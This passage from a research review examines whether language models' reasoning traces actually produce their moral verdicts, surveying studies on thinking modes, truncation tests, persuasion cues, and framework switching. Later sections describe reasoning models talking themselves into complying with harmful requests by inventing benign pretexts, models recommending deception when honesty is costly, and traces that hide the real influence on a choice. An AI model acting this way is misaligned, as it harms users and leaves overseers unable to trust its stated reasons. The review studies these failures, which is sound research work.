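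A model that changes its verdict on 5% of scenarios after longer reasoning could end up with more sound verdicts or fewer, as the following examples show (all numbers except the 5% are invented). If 95% of its first verdicts were sound and reasoning corrected the rest, all its final verdicts would be sound. If 70% were sound at first and every change was a correction, the share would rise to 75%. If every change was a mistake, the share would fall from 70% to 65%.

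Kang and colleagues could tell whether a changed answer in mathematics was an improvement because a program graded both the first and last answers. Madur's scenarios have no reference answers, so the study can't show whether any particular change of verdict was an improvement.

The comparison with mathematics shows that these models can usually give a moral verdict before they reason. QwQ-32B couldn't guess the AIME answers, whereas Madur's models gave the same verdict with and without thinking at least 91% of the time. Having only two options doesn't explain this agreement, because two coin tosses would match only half the time. Such a verdict may still be open to revision.

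### What greater agreement is worth

Where there is no answer key, agreement between different models is one indirect sign of better reasoning. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of pairs among the five models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur calls the result directional, because it wouldn't remain statistically significant after correcting for the study's roughly 20 comparisons.

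Dividing the scenarios by whether the models first agreed also favors this result. Scenarios chosen for disagreement will tend to show more agreement when measured again, just as the students with the lowest marks on one test tend to do better on the next. The 79 agreed scenarios could only move toward disagreement, and four of them did. When one of five models dissents, four of the ten pairs stop agreeing, so those four scenarios lost 16 agreeing pairs. The 21 disputed scenarios gained about 27, so more than half of the gain disappears when all 100 scenarios are counted. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely changed overall, from 0.781 to 0.789.

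Even a large rise in agreement would be hard to interpret. Agreement among five people who work separately on a dilemma is some evidence for their conclusion, but these five models aren't independent in that way. Madur notes that all five were almost certainly trained on the classic dilemmas and on what philosophers have written about them. Longer reasoning may simply make a model more likely to repeat the standard answer from its training data.

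A more useful sign is whether a verdict stays the same when a morally irrelevant detail changes, as in the swap test for the expense claim. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as nationality, religion or age. With thinking on, the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini each had one inconsistent scenario whether thinking was on or off.

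If a model's verdict depends on someone's religion, the model has usually made a mistake, whichever verdict is right. A drop in such inconsistency is therefore better evidence of improvement than agreement between models, but the drop was only four scenarios across five models. On another test, with ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten without thinking and on nine with it. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Some of the swaps also changed a person's criminal history or occupation, which can matter morally.

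One person wrote all of Madur's scenarios and no panel of ethicists reviewed them, so the results may depend on which dilemmas that person chose.

### When a judgment changes but the decision doesn't

Reasoning may change a judgment that seems relevant to a moral verdict without changing the verdict itself. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models about two patients who need the same kidney. The patients are alike except that Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the illness. Seven of the models could answer with thinking on or off.

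Thinking made these models hold Patient B more responsible. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.36 for responsibility for the disease and by 0.56 for responsibility for missing out on the kidney. In a second set of scenarios, the models had to give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide randomly. They decided randomly in 88.0% of cases with thinking on and 81.5% with it off. Thinking also made them slightly less likely to favor Patient A, although holding Patient B more responsible would seem to be a reason to do so.

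The change in decisions came mainly from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8% of cases without thinking and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose Patient A in at most 5% of cases in either mode, so thinking could not have lowered their rates by much.

This could be justification, since the models still chose to randomize whatever they concluded about responsibility. Hosseini and colleagues instead attribute it to a commitment to fairness. On a seven-point scale, the models gave an average rating of 5.6 to the claim that it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behavior, compared with 3.9 for people. The researchers also examined five models' explanations in 279 cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible but still randomized. In 97% of these cases, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then cited fairness.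 However, a simple keyword program classified most of the explanations, and citing fairness doesn't prove that fairness determined the model's choice.

Across all the models, the choice was Patient A 24.2% of the time when Patient B had known the risks and 7.5% of the time when Patient B had no easy way to know them. This is stronger evidence that the models were evaluating, because what Patient B knew is morally relevant. But these figures combine answers with and without thinking, so they don't show that reasoning caused the difference.

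The decisions also depended on what was already in the conversation. In the main experiment, each model could see the earlier scenarios and its own answers, and the models as a whole decided randomly 83% of the time. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, this fell to 64%, a much larger change than switching thinking on produced. A model that sees its earlier answers may be inclined to repeat them.

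The study also shows that models can agree with each other but not with people. Most of the models overwhelmingly chose to randomize, while 67.6% of the people in the original human study gave the kidney to Patient A. The people may be wrong, and there is no consensus among ethicists that past behavior should count. But the models' close agreement looks more like a shared norm than independent discoveries of the right answer.

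### Content or length

When reasoning does change a choice, the cause may be the amount of text written before the answer rather than its content. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with a control task of equal length.

The study compares what a model judges to be right with what it does under pressure. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital earns a bonus if the average is under 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When told that it was Dana and had to reply with a single letter, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

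In 19% of the scenarios where pressure had some influence on this model, it usually acted against its own judgment. These scenarios were selected partly for such behavior, so the figure isn't a general rate. The model had reasoned before judging but not before acting. In matched scenarios without the pressure, the rate was still 10%, so about half of the gap between judgment and action comes from other factors, including that difference in reasoning. Of the five models tested, only OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear effect of pressure across the full set of scenarios.

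Reblitz-Richardson then had these two models write up to 512 tokens before acting. In one condition they reasoned about what was at stake, and in the control condition they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the option that broke the norm.

| Comparison | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instead of restating | −7.7 | −35.0 |
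| Reasoning instead of a restatement cut short | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Cutting the restatement short | +3.4 | −3.0 (could be chance) |
| Adding one sentence that names the norm to the restatement | −2.5 | not tested |

Llama's probability of breaking the norm was roughly 50% after restating the situation and 15% after reasoning about it. OLMo-3's was roughly 28% after restating and 20% after reasoning. Both tasks had the same length limit, so length alone can't explain the difference between them. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8% of the time, compared with 90% for Llama, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. But cutting off OLMo-3's restatement made it more likely to break the norm, so the interruption doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning either.

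On OLMo-3, a sentence that named the norm at stake, without any argument, accounts for about a third of the effect (uncertainty range 18% to 64%). The rest came with the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model weighed the considerations or just restated the norm several more times.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, put less weight on the content of the reasoning. They gave models dilemmas in which the user would lose something by being honest. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. When the models had to answer at once, they recommended honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the potential loss grew. They recommended it more often when they reasoned first, and in most models longer reasoning strengthened the effect.

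To test whether the content of the reasoning traces explained this, the researchers cut off traces from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model before the decision became explicit and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict each decision. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

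The traces are more informative than that description suggests. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the traces that ended in deception and only about 3% of those that ended in honesty. Because the sample was half honest and half deceptive, its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. However, nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed a trace that gave no clear sign of them.

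Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty is the more stable answer, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model towards it. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new reasoning trace or added random noise to the model's internal activations, deceptive answers flipped much more often than honest ones. Some of this follows from the models' overall preference for honesty. A model that answered at random, choosing honesty 80% of the time, would change 80% of its deceptive answers on a second attempt and only 20% of its honest ones. However, the researchers also forced an answer after each sentence of a trace. Even in traces that ended in deception, the stretches of deceptive answers were shorter than the honest stretches, which a simple preference for honesty explains less easily.

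If this account is right, reasoning can improve a model's recommendation without the model evaluating anything, because the model is returning to a default. The change wouldn't follow from the reasons in the trace, nor would the model be defending its first verdict. The researchers found that asking a model to reason could make it more honest even before it had written anything.

The two studies are compatible. Reblitz-Richardson's control removes the effect of writing text of any kind, and reasoning still has an effect. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, at least when models choose how to act under pressure. Running the same control on Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas would show how much of the rise in honesty remains when reasoning is compared with restating the dilemma at equal length.

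### Whether the new choice is better

In the hospital scenario, reasoning moves a model towards an honest report, which most people would call an improvement. In most of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, though, following the rule also does less harm. The study therefore includes 264 more in which following the rule conflicts with reducing harm. In these, the model can follow a written approval procedure while someone else suffers a loss, openly break the procedure to stop that, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss.

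Reasoning made OLMo-3 7.6 points less likely to break the procedure and prevent the loss, and 12.3 points more likely to follow the procedure. Its shift away from breaking the rule was almost the same as in the earlier scenarios, even though following the rule now caused harm. If its reasoning took the harm into account, the shift should have been different. Llama's shift was only 5.0 points, about a seventh of its earlier one, and its answers moved towards contacting the approver. This is consistent with giving some weight to both the rule and the loss. However, the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

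OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B changed its choices much more. In 258 of these scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's forced one-letter answer with the answer it gave after its usual reasoning. The model chose the same option both times in only 124. After reasoning, it broke the procedure to prevent the loss in 65 scenarios, down from 140, and followed the procedure in 84, up from 27.

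Part of this change may come from forcing a reasoning model to answer without reasoning. In separate checks, the letters it chose when forced to answer matched the answers it gave freely only about 69% to 77% of the time. Even so, its choice changed in more than half of the scenarios, far above the flip rates in Madur's study, so moral choices can change a lot with reasoning.

It is much less clear that the verdicts improved. Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of the scenarios and preferred to prevent the loss in nine of them. By that standard, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning made its choices worse. Someone who thinks approval procedures protect people who don't appear in the scenario might disagree. A high flip rate is therefore no better a measure of evaluation than a low one unless we can judge whether the flips are improvements.

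One way to judge this would be to write dilemmas in which a stated fact rules out the tempting first verdict, as in the bat-and-ball trick question. The expense claim dilemma could include, near the end, the fact that the company pays a flat $80 for taxis whether or not the employee takes one. The colleague then hasn't padded anything, so a model that first advised speaking to them privately about dishonesty should withdraw the accusation. This would test only the modest version of the hopeful view.

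### What the thinking switch leaves out

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on math and code. Switching thinking on or off doesn't change the model's training, so it shows only what a reasoning trace adds to an already trained model. If the training had improved the model's first verdict, both modes would benefit, and the comparison would not detect it. This is plausible, since Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly improved models' first answers.

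Some of the largest effects came from conventional models, which weren't trained to write long reasoning traces. For example, reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probability of breaking a norm by 35 points. Most of the models in Yuan and colleagues' main experiments were also conventional. Reasoning before a moral choice can therefore have a large effect even in a model that hasn't learned the habits of reasoning models.

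Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after its RLVR stage. Pressure affected the model's actions more than its judgments, and the difference grew by only 0.4 percentage points after RLVR. For Tulu 3, the difference fell by 0.1 points, which could be chance. The models gave both judgments and actions as a single letter, so the comparison shows almost no effect on quick choices and can't show whether the training changed how they reason.

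Separating the two effects would require testing one model with thinking off and with it on, both before and after math and code training. If thinking corrected more bad first verdicts after the training than before, without reversing more good ones, the training would have made the model's moral reasoning more useful. If verdicts improved just as much with thinking off as with it on, the training would have improved the model's first verdicts, and longer reasoning would have added nothing to that improvement.

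## Whether the stated reasons produce the moral verdict

Comparing verdicts with thinking on and off can show that a reasoning trace affected the outcome, but not that the reasons in it did. To test that, researchers have to alter the trace, or change the question and check whether the trace reflects the change.

### Four tests

For the padded expense claim, the main tests would work like this:

1. Cut the trace short and ask for the answer. If the model recommends a private word after one sentence as firmly as after ten, its verdict didn't need the other nine.
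2. Track the model's confidence as the trace unfolds. If fairness to the employer counts for anything, confidence in the private word should move when the model considers it.
3. Reverse the order of reasons and decision. Reasons that the model writes after deciding can't have produced the decision, so they are a sample of what its justifications look like.
4. Add an influence, such as "I'd be so happy if nobody got reported", and check whether the verdict moves and whether the trace gives the influence as a reason.

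The truncation test comes from a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues. *LIFT* (2025) writes it as a formula:

> dependence on step i and all later steps = log P(answer, given the whole trace) − log P(answer, given only the steps before i)

Suppose the model would recommend the private word with probability 0.96 after its full trace and 0.95 before writing it. The difference in log probability is log(0.96/0.95), or about 0.01, so the trace hardly mattered. If the probability before writing were 0.40, the difference would be about 0.88.

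Cutting a trace tests whether the model needs the text, while planting an error in it, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out, tests whether the text constrains what the model writes next. The two tests could easily give different results on moral questions. A model that already has a verdict doesn't need its reasons, but it might still follow them if someone rewrote them to favor reporting the colleague.

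Cutting the reasoning trace off after every step and forcing an answer each time gives a confidence curve. If the curve levels off early, the model may have settled on its answer and kept writing, a possibility that *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) examines. Researchers have to force the answer because, with random sampling switched off, a model that continues its own trace always ends at the same answer, which would make the answer look settled from the first word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one the model settled on before the trace begins.

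Reading the trace is quicker but less reliable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model judge to check for early commitment, defined as a verdict in the first third of the analysis, before the evaluated model has properly examined the other side. The judge skips any opening summary of the story and looks for signs such as immediately calling one person selfish. But a model can decide before presenting both sides, or state a verdict early and later withdraw it.

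### Confidence on commonsense questions

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked confidence on "soft-reasoning" tasks, mostly ones where earlier research had found that writing a trace helped little or not at all. The tasks were two sets of commonsense questions, a set of semi-symbolic reasoning problems, American law school admission test questions and graduate-level science questions. All were multiple choice, so the researchers could measure the probability of each option after every step.

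One study tested three conventional models, two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three distilled models, trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. The distilled models' final answer differed from the one they gave before the reasoning trace in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the conventional models and 24% for the two trained by reinforcement learning.

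The confidence curves fit these figures. The distilled models' confidence in their final answer rose during the trace, often sharply at the last step. Conventional models mostly had flat curves, except on harder tasks such as the science questions, and Qwen3-32B's curves were often flat too. QwQ-32B's confidence moved more, even when it kept its first answer, as one would expect if it checked that answer before keeping it. A flat curve is also weaker evidence of justification than it looks, because the published curves are averages. If confidence drops early in one trace and late in another, the average shows only a shallow dip.

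Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Imitating R1's worked solutions may have given the distilled models procedures they could apply to many kinds of question. It may also have mattered that the distilled models, unlike the others, had no further training on human preferences, since such training can favor traces that people like to read.

It may also matter that the distilled models started out much less certain. A model whose first answer was a random guess among four options would end up changing it 75% of the time, not far above the distilled models' 65%. The argument from necessity may therefore apply to the distilled models here. The conventional models often reached similar accuracy while relying much less on their traces.

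The distilled models give the hopeful view some support. They learned to reason from a model with extensive math and code training, and their traces affected their answers on commonsense questions. But they learned by imitating that model, not through reinforcement learning. The two models that were trained by reinforcement learning changed their answers no more often than conventional models, although more of their changes were corrections. QwQ-32B, which needed its trace on the AIME, mostly kept its first answers on the commonsense questions. Moral questions are probably more like these questions than like the AIME, since Madur's models also rarely changed their verdicts.

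Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added misleading cues, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", and examined the cases where the model switched to X. In some distilled models, traces that never mentioned the cue still raised the model's confidence in X step by step. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in X was high from the start, even when the trace gave the cue as the reason. A trace can therefore help produce an answer while omitting the real reason for it, or state that reason accurately without affecting the answer.

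Reblitz-Richardson runs something close to a truncation test on moral choices by forcing an answer after reasoning of different lengths. On Llama-3.1, 64 tokens of reasoning lowered the probability of breaking the norm by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 32 to 35 points for longer reasoning. More than half of the effect therefore came from the first few sentences, but further reasoning still shifted the choice, so it wasn't fully settled at the start for this model.

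### Reasons before and after a decision

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems and had them either reason step by step and then decide, or decide and then explain. In each problem, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups to save. The groups contain one to five people and vary in gender, age, social status and fitness.

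Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were outcome-based (consequentialist), such as saving more lives or saving people with longer to live. The other eight were duty-based (deontological), such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The main measure was:

> score = share of outcome-based reasons − share of duty-based reasons

The score averaged 0.052 for reasons before the decision and 0.230 for reasons after it, so outcome-based reasons made up 52.6% of the total before and 61.5% after. Reasons before the decision were split almost evenly on average, although Samway and colleagues describe them as mainly duty-based. Duty-based reasons were the majority only in dilemmas about gender and, narrowly, social status.

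Models also favored saving the larger group more when they reasoned first, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, compared with 0.641 when they decided first. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that must decide immediately relies on associations from its training, such as those between types of people, and then constructs a justification based on outcomes.

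That may be right, but the change in decisions makes the change in reasons hard to interpret. Saving more lives can't be the reason for saving one doctor and letting five criminals die. The doctor's future contribution to society can be, but that also counts as an outcome-based reason. The models may therefore have given different reasons only because they made different choices. Comparing only the dilemmas where both orders led to the same choice would rule this out.

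When a model states its decision before its reasons, the written reasons can't have caused the decision. They may still be true, because a model can take the number of lives into account without writing it down. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, which it calls deferred commitment. A model can name its secret number at the end of a guessing game without having picked one at the start. Similarly, a model's explanation of a decision isn't evidence that it had that reason when it decided.

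Reasons written before a decision did not necessarily produce it. Across models, how often a model saved the larger group correlated more strongly with the reasons it wrote beforehand than with those it wrote afterwards. Samway and colleagues read this as a sign that reasoning before a decision is more faithful, but note that it can't establish cause. A model that already tends to save more people would also tend to write about saving more people.

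They also compared six reasoning models with similar conventional models that reasoned before deciding. The reasoning models scored about 0.16 higher on average, meaning their traces contained more outcome-based reasons, as explanations written after a decision do. Yet the reasoning models saved the larger group more often, whereas deciding first made models save it less often. A high share of outcome-based reasons is therefore not reliable evidence that a model is justifying a decision it has already made. The biggest increases in saving the larger group came from two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 itself differed very little from DeepSeek-V3 on either measure.

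### Pushing a verdict in both directions

If adding one sentence to a question changes the verdict, researchers know what caused the change and can look for it in the trace. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups had one to ten people and differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favoring one group, and with a matching cue favoring the other.

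There were seven kinds of cue:

- an emotional plea
- a survey result
- the user's own preference
- vague hearsay
- a claim about what a helpful AI would choose
- an instruction to play a member of one group
- three examples in which the favored group won despite being smaller

The cues moved choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points: 17.7 on a version of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and 12.3 on a version of DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral conflicts. Repeating the questions without cues changed choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the shifts. The researchers also tried irrelevant sentences with the same grammar, such as one saying that a survey found one group listens to more jazz. In all but one of the tested configurations, the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant sentences, which suggests that the models were responding mainly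 to the cues' content.

Some cues backfired. With reasoning on and no cue, GPT-5.2 chose the old over the young 42% of the time. This fell to 16% when the user preferred to save the young, but it also fell to 29% when the user preferred to save the old. On the main task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went in the wrong direction.

On the main task, reasoning reduced the effect of emotional pleas, user preferences and role-play by an average of 65%, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. This may be because, in the traces, models often rejected social pressure on principle but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. Grok, for instance, identified that the examples favored right-handed people and looked for a hypothesis on which right-handed people would be worth more. Finding the rule behind a few examples is useful in a puzzle, but here it led a model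 to look for reasons to discriminate. Whether math and code training strengthens this tendency is unknown, because the experiment only switched reasoning on and off.

Blandfort and colleagues also classified traces from the main task by how they treated the cue. Choices tended to shift a lot when the model wrote that it would follow the cue, and the median shift was zero when it rejected the cue. The stated reasons therefore tracked the choices overall, but they were much less reliable in individual cases, and some large shifts came with traces that never mentioned the cue.

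When a cue led a model to save a clearly smaller group, most traces with an identifiable main reason referred to the cue. The stated reasons changed with the verdict, so these traces pass the influence test. But a user's preference is a poor reason to let more people die, so a trace can accurately report what influenced the verdict and still contain bad moral reasoning.

A mismatch between reason and verdict can also be a simple mistake. In 38 traces without any cue, the main reason was saving more lives, yet the model chose the smaller group. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 36 of these and seems to have confused the two options.

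When a cue backfired on the main task, the trace often included an argument about fairness. After a cue in favor of Americans, for example, a model might save nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid national bias. On BBQ, the researchers analyzed only DeepSeek's traces, and the model explicitly resisted the cue in this way in about 5% of the backfires. More often, it mentioned the cue and chose the other way without explaining why.

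In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them after they had made their choice. In 78% of backfire trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. The models gave these denials in answers to follow-up questions, not in their traces, so the denials are after-the-fact explanations.

Many of the model's statements that the cue had no effect could be true. In the GPT-5.2 example, the share of choices for the young rose from 58% to 71% when the user preferred the old. The cue may have changed as few as 13 of every 71 choices for the young, in which case the model could correctly say that it had no effect on the other 58. The shift in the overall rate doesn't show which answers the cue changed.

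Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios used incentives to influence the models, and removing the incentive tests whether reasoning counteracts that influence specifically. With the incentive present, Llama-3.1's probability of breaking the norm after reasoning was 30% of its probability after only restating the situation. Without the incentive, it was 32%. The figures for OLMo-3 were 72% and 73%. Reasoning seems to have discouraged norm-breaking in general. There was no clear sign that the models recognized the incentive as a bad reason, although the study can't rule out a smaller effect of that kind.

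### Justifications that don't fit the choice

If a model's reasons produce its verdict, they should at least support it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tests this on more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. AI judges placed each response on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages, whereas about half of human adults reason at stage 4.

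Overall, the models' justifications matched their actions fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave a stage 5 or 6 justification for an action more typical of stage 3 or 4, which the paper calls "moral decoupling". It was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage can choose opposite actions. The office worker might report the expense claim because the rules require it (stage 4) or because everyone who files honest claims deserves fair treatment (stage 5). Calling an action "stage 4" therefore requires a judgment about which reasons usually go with it. A better sign of decoupling would be a contradiction, such as a response stating that honesty must come before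 loyalty and then advising the worker to help hide the claim.

The judges also graded the explanations in the models' responses, not their reasoning traces. A reasoning model may write one set of considerations in its trace and a more polished set in its answer, so the trace may have produced the choice even when the explanation in the answer doesn't match it.

The good results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking only slightly support the hopeful view. Both are among the largest models in the study, so their size could explain the result as easily as their reasoning training. Skilled justification after the fact would also produce consistent answers. A model that settles on the private word and then picks compassion as its principle will give reasons that fit its verdict perfectly. So although a clear mismatch is evidence that the stated reasons didn't produce the verdict, a match is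 poor evidence that they did.

### Backtracking or drift between moral frameworks

A model that switches moral theories partway through a trace could be backtracking because it found that its first argument fails, or it could be drifting, with each new consideration replacing the last for no particular reason. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) measured how often these switches occur.

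One study had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 scenarios from three moral benchmarks in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at each step, according to how much the step relied on duties, consequences, character, principles nobody could reasonably reject, or mutual advantage. The top-scoring framework changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only about one trace in six kept the same one throughout.

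These figures probably overstate how much the models' reasoning changed. The leading framework typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another one ahead. The instructions also differed at each step. All three models became more outcome-based at the third step, which told them to consider multiple perspectives, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have caused the shift.

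The evidence is mixed on whether switching frameworks makes the answers worse, as it should if switching were mostly drift. Traces that never switched agreed with the benchmark's label 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for traces that switched at every step. GPT-5 did 6.7 points better when it never switched, while Llama did 2.2 points worse. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, restricting step-by-step reasoning to a single framework lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. This suggests that using several frameworks helps, but the 53.4% is an average over all five frameworks, including any that suited the scenario badly.

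The scoring model and the human annotators rated the switches very differently. The scoring model gave Llama's traces an average of 0.191 out of 1 for how well they justified their switches. But 17.7% of those traces had no switches and automatically received a 1, so the traces that did switch averaged only about 0.02. Human annotators accepted 94.4% of the switches they examined as logically justified. The gap is too large for either rating to establish whether the models had good reasons to switch.

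Huang and colleagues also tried to persuade models to change their judgments, using 40 traces and three kinds of persuasion. Models changed or modified their judgment in 88.3% of attempts after traces that switched frameworks and 68.3% after traces that didn't. A verdict that had survived real objections should be harder to overturn, so this points towards drift. But the difference came mostly from arguments that reframed the case in terms of consequences (80% against 40%), and a model that evaluates should sometimes change its verdict in response to a good argument. Appeals to authority, which give much less reason to change a moral verdict, succeeded at least 95% of the time with both kinds of trace. The overall difference is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.015 suggests, because the 120 attempts came from only 40 traces.

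Counting switches can't identify backtracking. A trace about the expense claim might contain the arguments that the worker has a duty to be honest, that a report could get the colleague fired, and that a decent person would talk to them first. It switches between three frameworks without giving up any of these arguments. Another trace might backtrack by dropping the plan for quiet repayment because the accounts department would have to know, but the reasoning is about consequences throughout, so the measure would register no switch. Huang and colleagues note that their measures can't represent a return to an earlier step.

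Researchers could instead find places where a model rejects one of its earlier arguments, delete the rejection, and let the model continue. If it then returned to the verdict that the rejected argument supported, the rejection had affected the outcome. If the verdict stayed the same, they could repeat the test with the later arguments against the rejected one also deleted, since the model may have had more than one reason to give it up.

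## Whether math and code training makes models argue for what they are inclined to do

With most moral questions, it is hard to know what a model was inclined to do or whether it should have done it. Requests for help with a serious crime are easier to study, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should refuse them, and safety-trained models normally do. If such a model starts to comply after further training on only math, science or code, its reasoning traces may show how it came to comply instead of refusing.

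### Talking itself into complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine openly released reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Five had learned by imitating reasoning traces. One, made by Huan and colleagues, was trained with reinforcement learning on math alone. The other three had mixed or undocumented training. None of them had learned to reason from harmful material.

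Each model got 313 harmful requests and up to 500 tokens for its reasoning trace. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 (safe) to 5, and Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as unsafe. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the conventional models.

The threshold is low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one significant detail can score a 2. But the low threshold matters little for s1.1-7B, the model Yong and Bach studied most closely. In the cases they analyzed in detail, about 90% of its answers scored a 3, meaning they accurately outlined how to do what the user asked.

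In 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, the trace contained at least one sentence in which the model justified complying, for example by assuming, without any hint from the user, that the request was for research or a story, or that answering could do some good. In more than 85% of these traces, the model had also recognized that the request was harmful. A high figure is to be expected, because GPT-5's instructions for finding such sentences defined them as excuses made by a model that understands the harm.

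In one trace, s1.1-7B rejects an assumption that supported complying with the request but still plans to comply. The model first supposes that the user wants something for teaching, then writes "Wait" and notes that the wording suggests a real project. Two sentences later, it supposes that the user is just curious or is writing a story. A failed check in the number puzzle eliminates the answer, but this one eliminated only a reason for complying, which the model replaced with another.

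A model can reasonably consider why someone might be asking, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user as a fact. Assuming that the colleague with the padded expense claim would lose their job is a similar mistake. Under the modest version of the hopeful view, math training should make models better at catching such invented facts. These traces count against that view, but they don't show that the models got worse, because the conventional models wrote no traces to compare.

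### What else could explain the rise

Self-persuasion can't account for all the unsafe answers. Even with the lowest rate of unsafe answers (60%) and the highest share of self-persuasion (60%), 24% of all requests would still get an unsafe answer with no excuse in the trace, about five times the original rate. Perhaps the training made the models more willing to do what users ask, and the excuses were a by-product.

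Yong and Bach found direct signs that s1.1-7B was more willing to comply with harmful requests than the Qwen model it was built from. They had the Qwen model answer questions under instructions to always help or always refuse, and used the difference in its internal activations to measure compliance. On the harmful requests, the Qwen model's activations were strongly towards the refusal end of this measure, while those of s1.1-7B were strongly towards the compliance end. They took this measurement at the end of the request, before the model had written any of its trace, so the inclination came before the reasoning, as the justification view predicts.

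The excuses may still have had an effect. In 102 traces that contained self-persuasion, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite the self-persuading sentence until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. This control keeps everything before the sentence the same, but it measures internal activations, not whether the model went on to refuse. Yong and Bach also cite *SafeChain*, a 2025 paper by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues, which found that reasoning models are much safer when forced to answer without thinking. The model seems to start out inclined to comply and then talk itself out of its remaining reluctance, since neither result fits a decision made entirely in advance.

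Another possibility is that the models had lost their safety training, as conventional models often do after further training on harmless data. Yong and Bach reply that the reasoning models still knew what was harmful, since they labeled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. A model can also keep its knowledge of what is harmful but lose the habit of acting on it. Yong and Bach's measures of compliance and perceived harm were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The study also has no comparison model trained on an equal number of harmless examples without long reasoning, which it would need to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of any further training.

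The 500-token limit may also have inflated the figures. A model that normally writes thousands of tokens had to answer after a few paragraphs, possibly before it reached an objection that would have stopped it. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, cutting a text short made OLMo-3 slightly more likely to break a norm. However, a longer limit would also let the model write more excuses. And 500 tokens are enough to reach a refusal, since s1.1-7B refused nearly all the requests under the same limit once its training included a few safety examples.

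### Imitation or reinforcement learning

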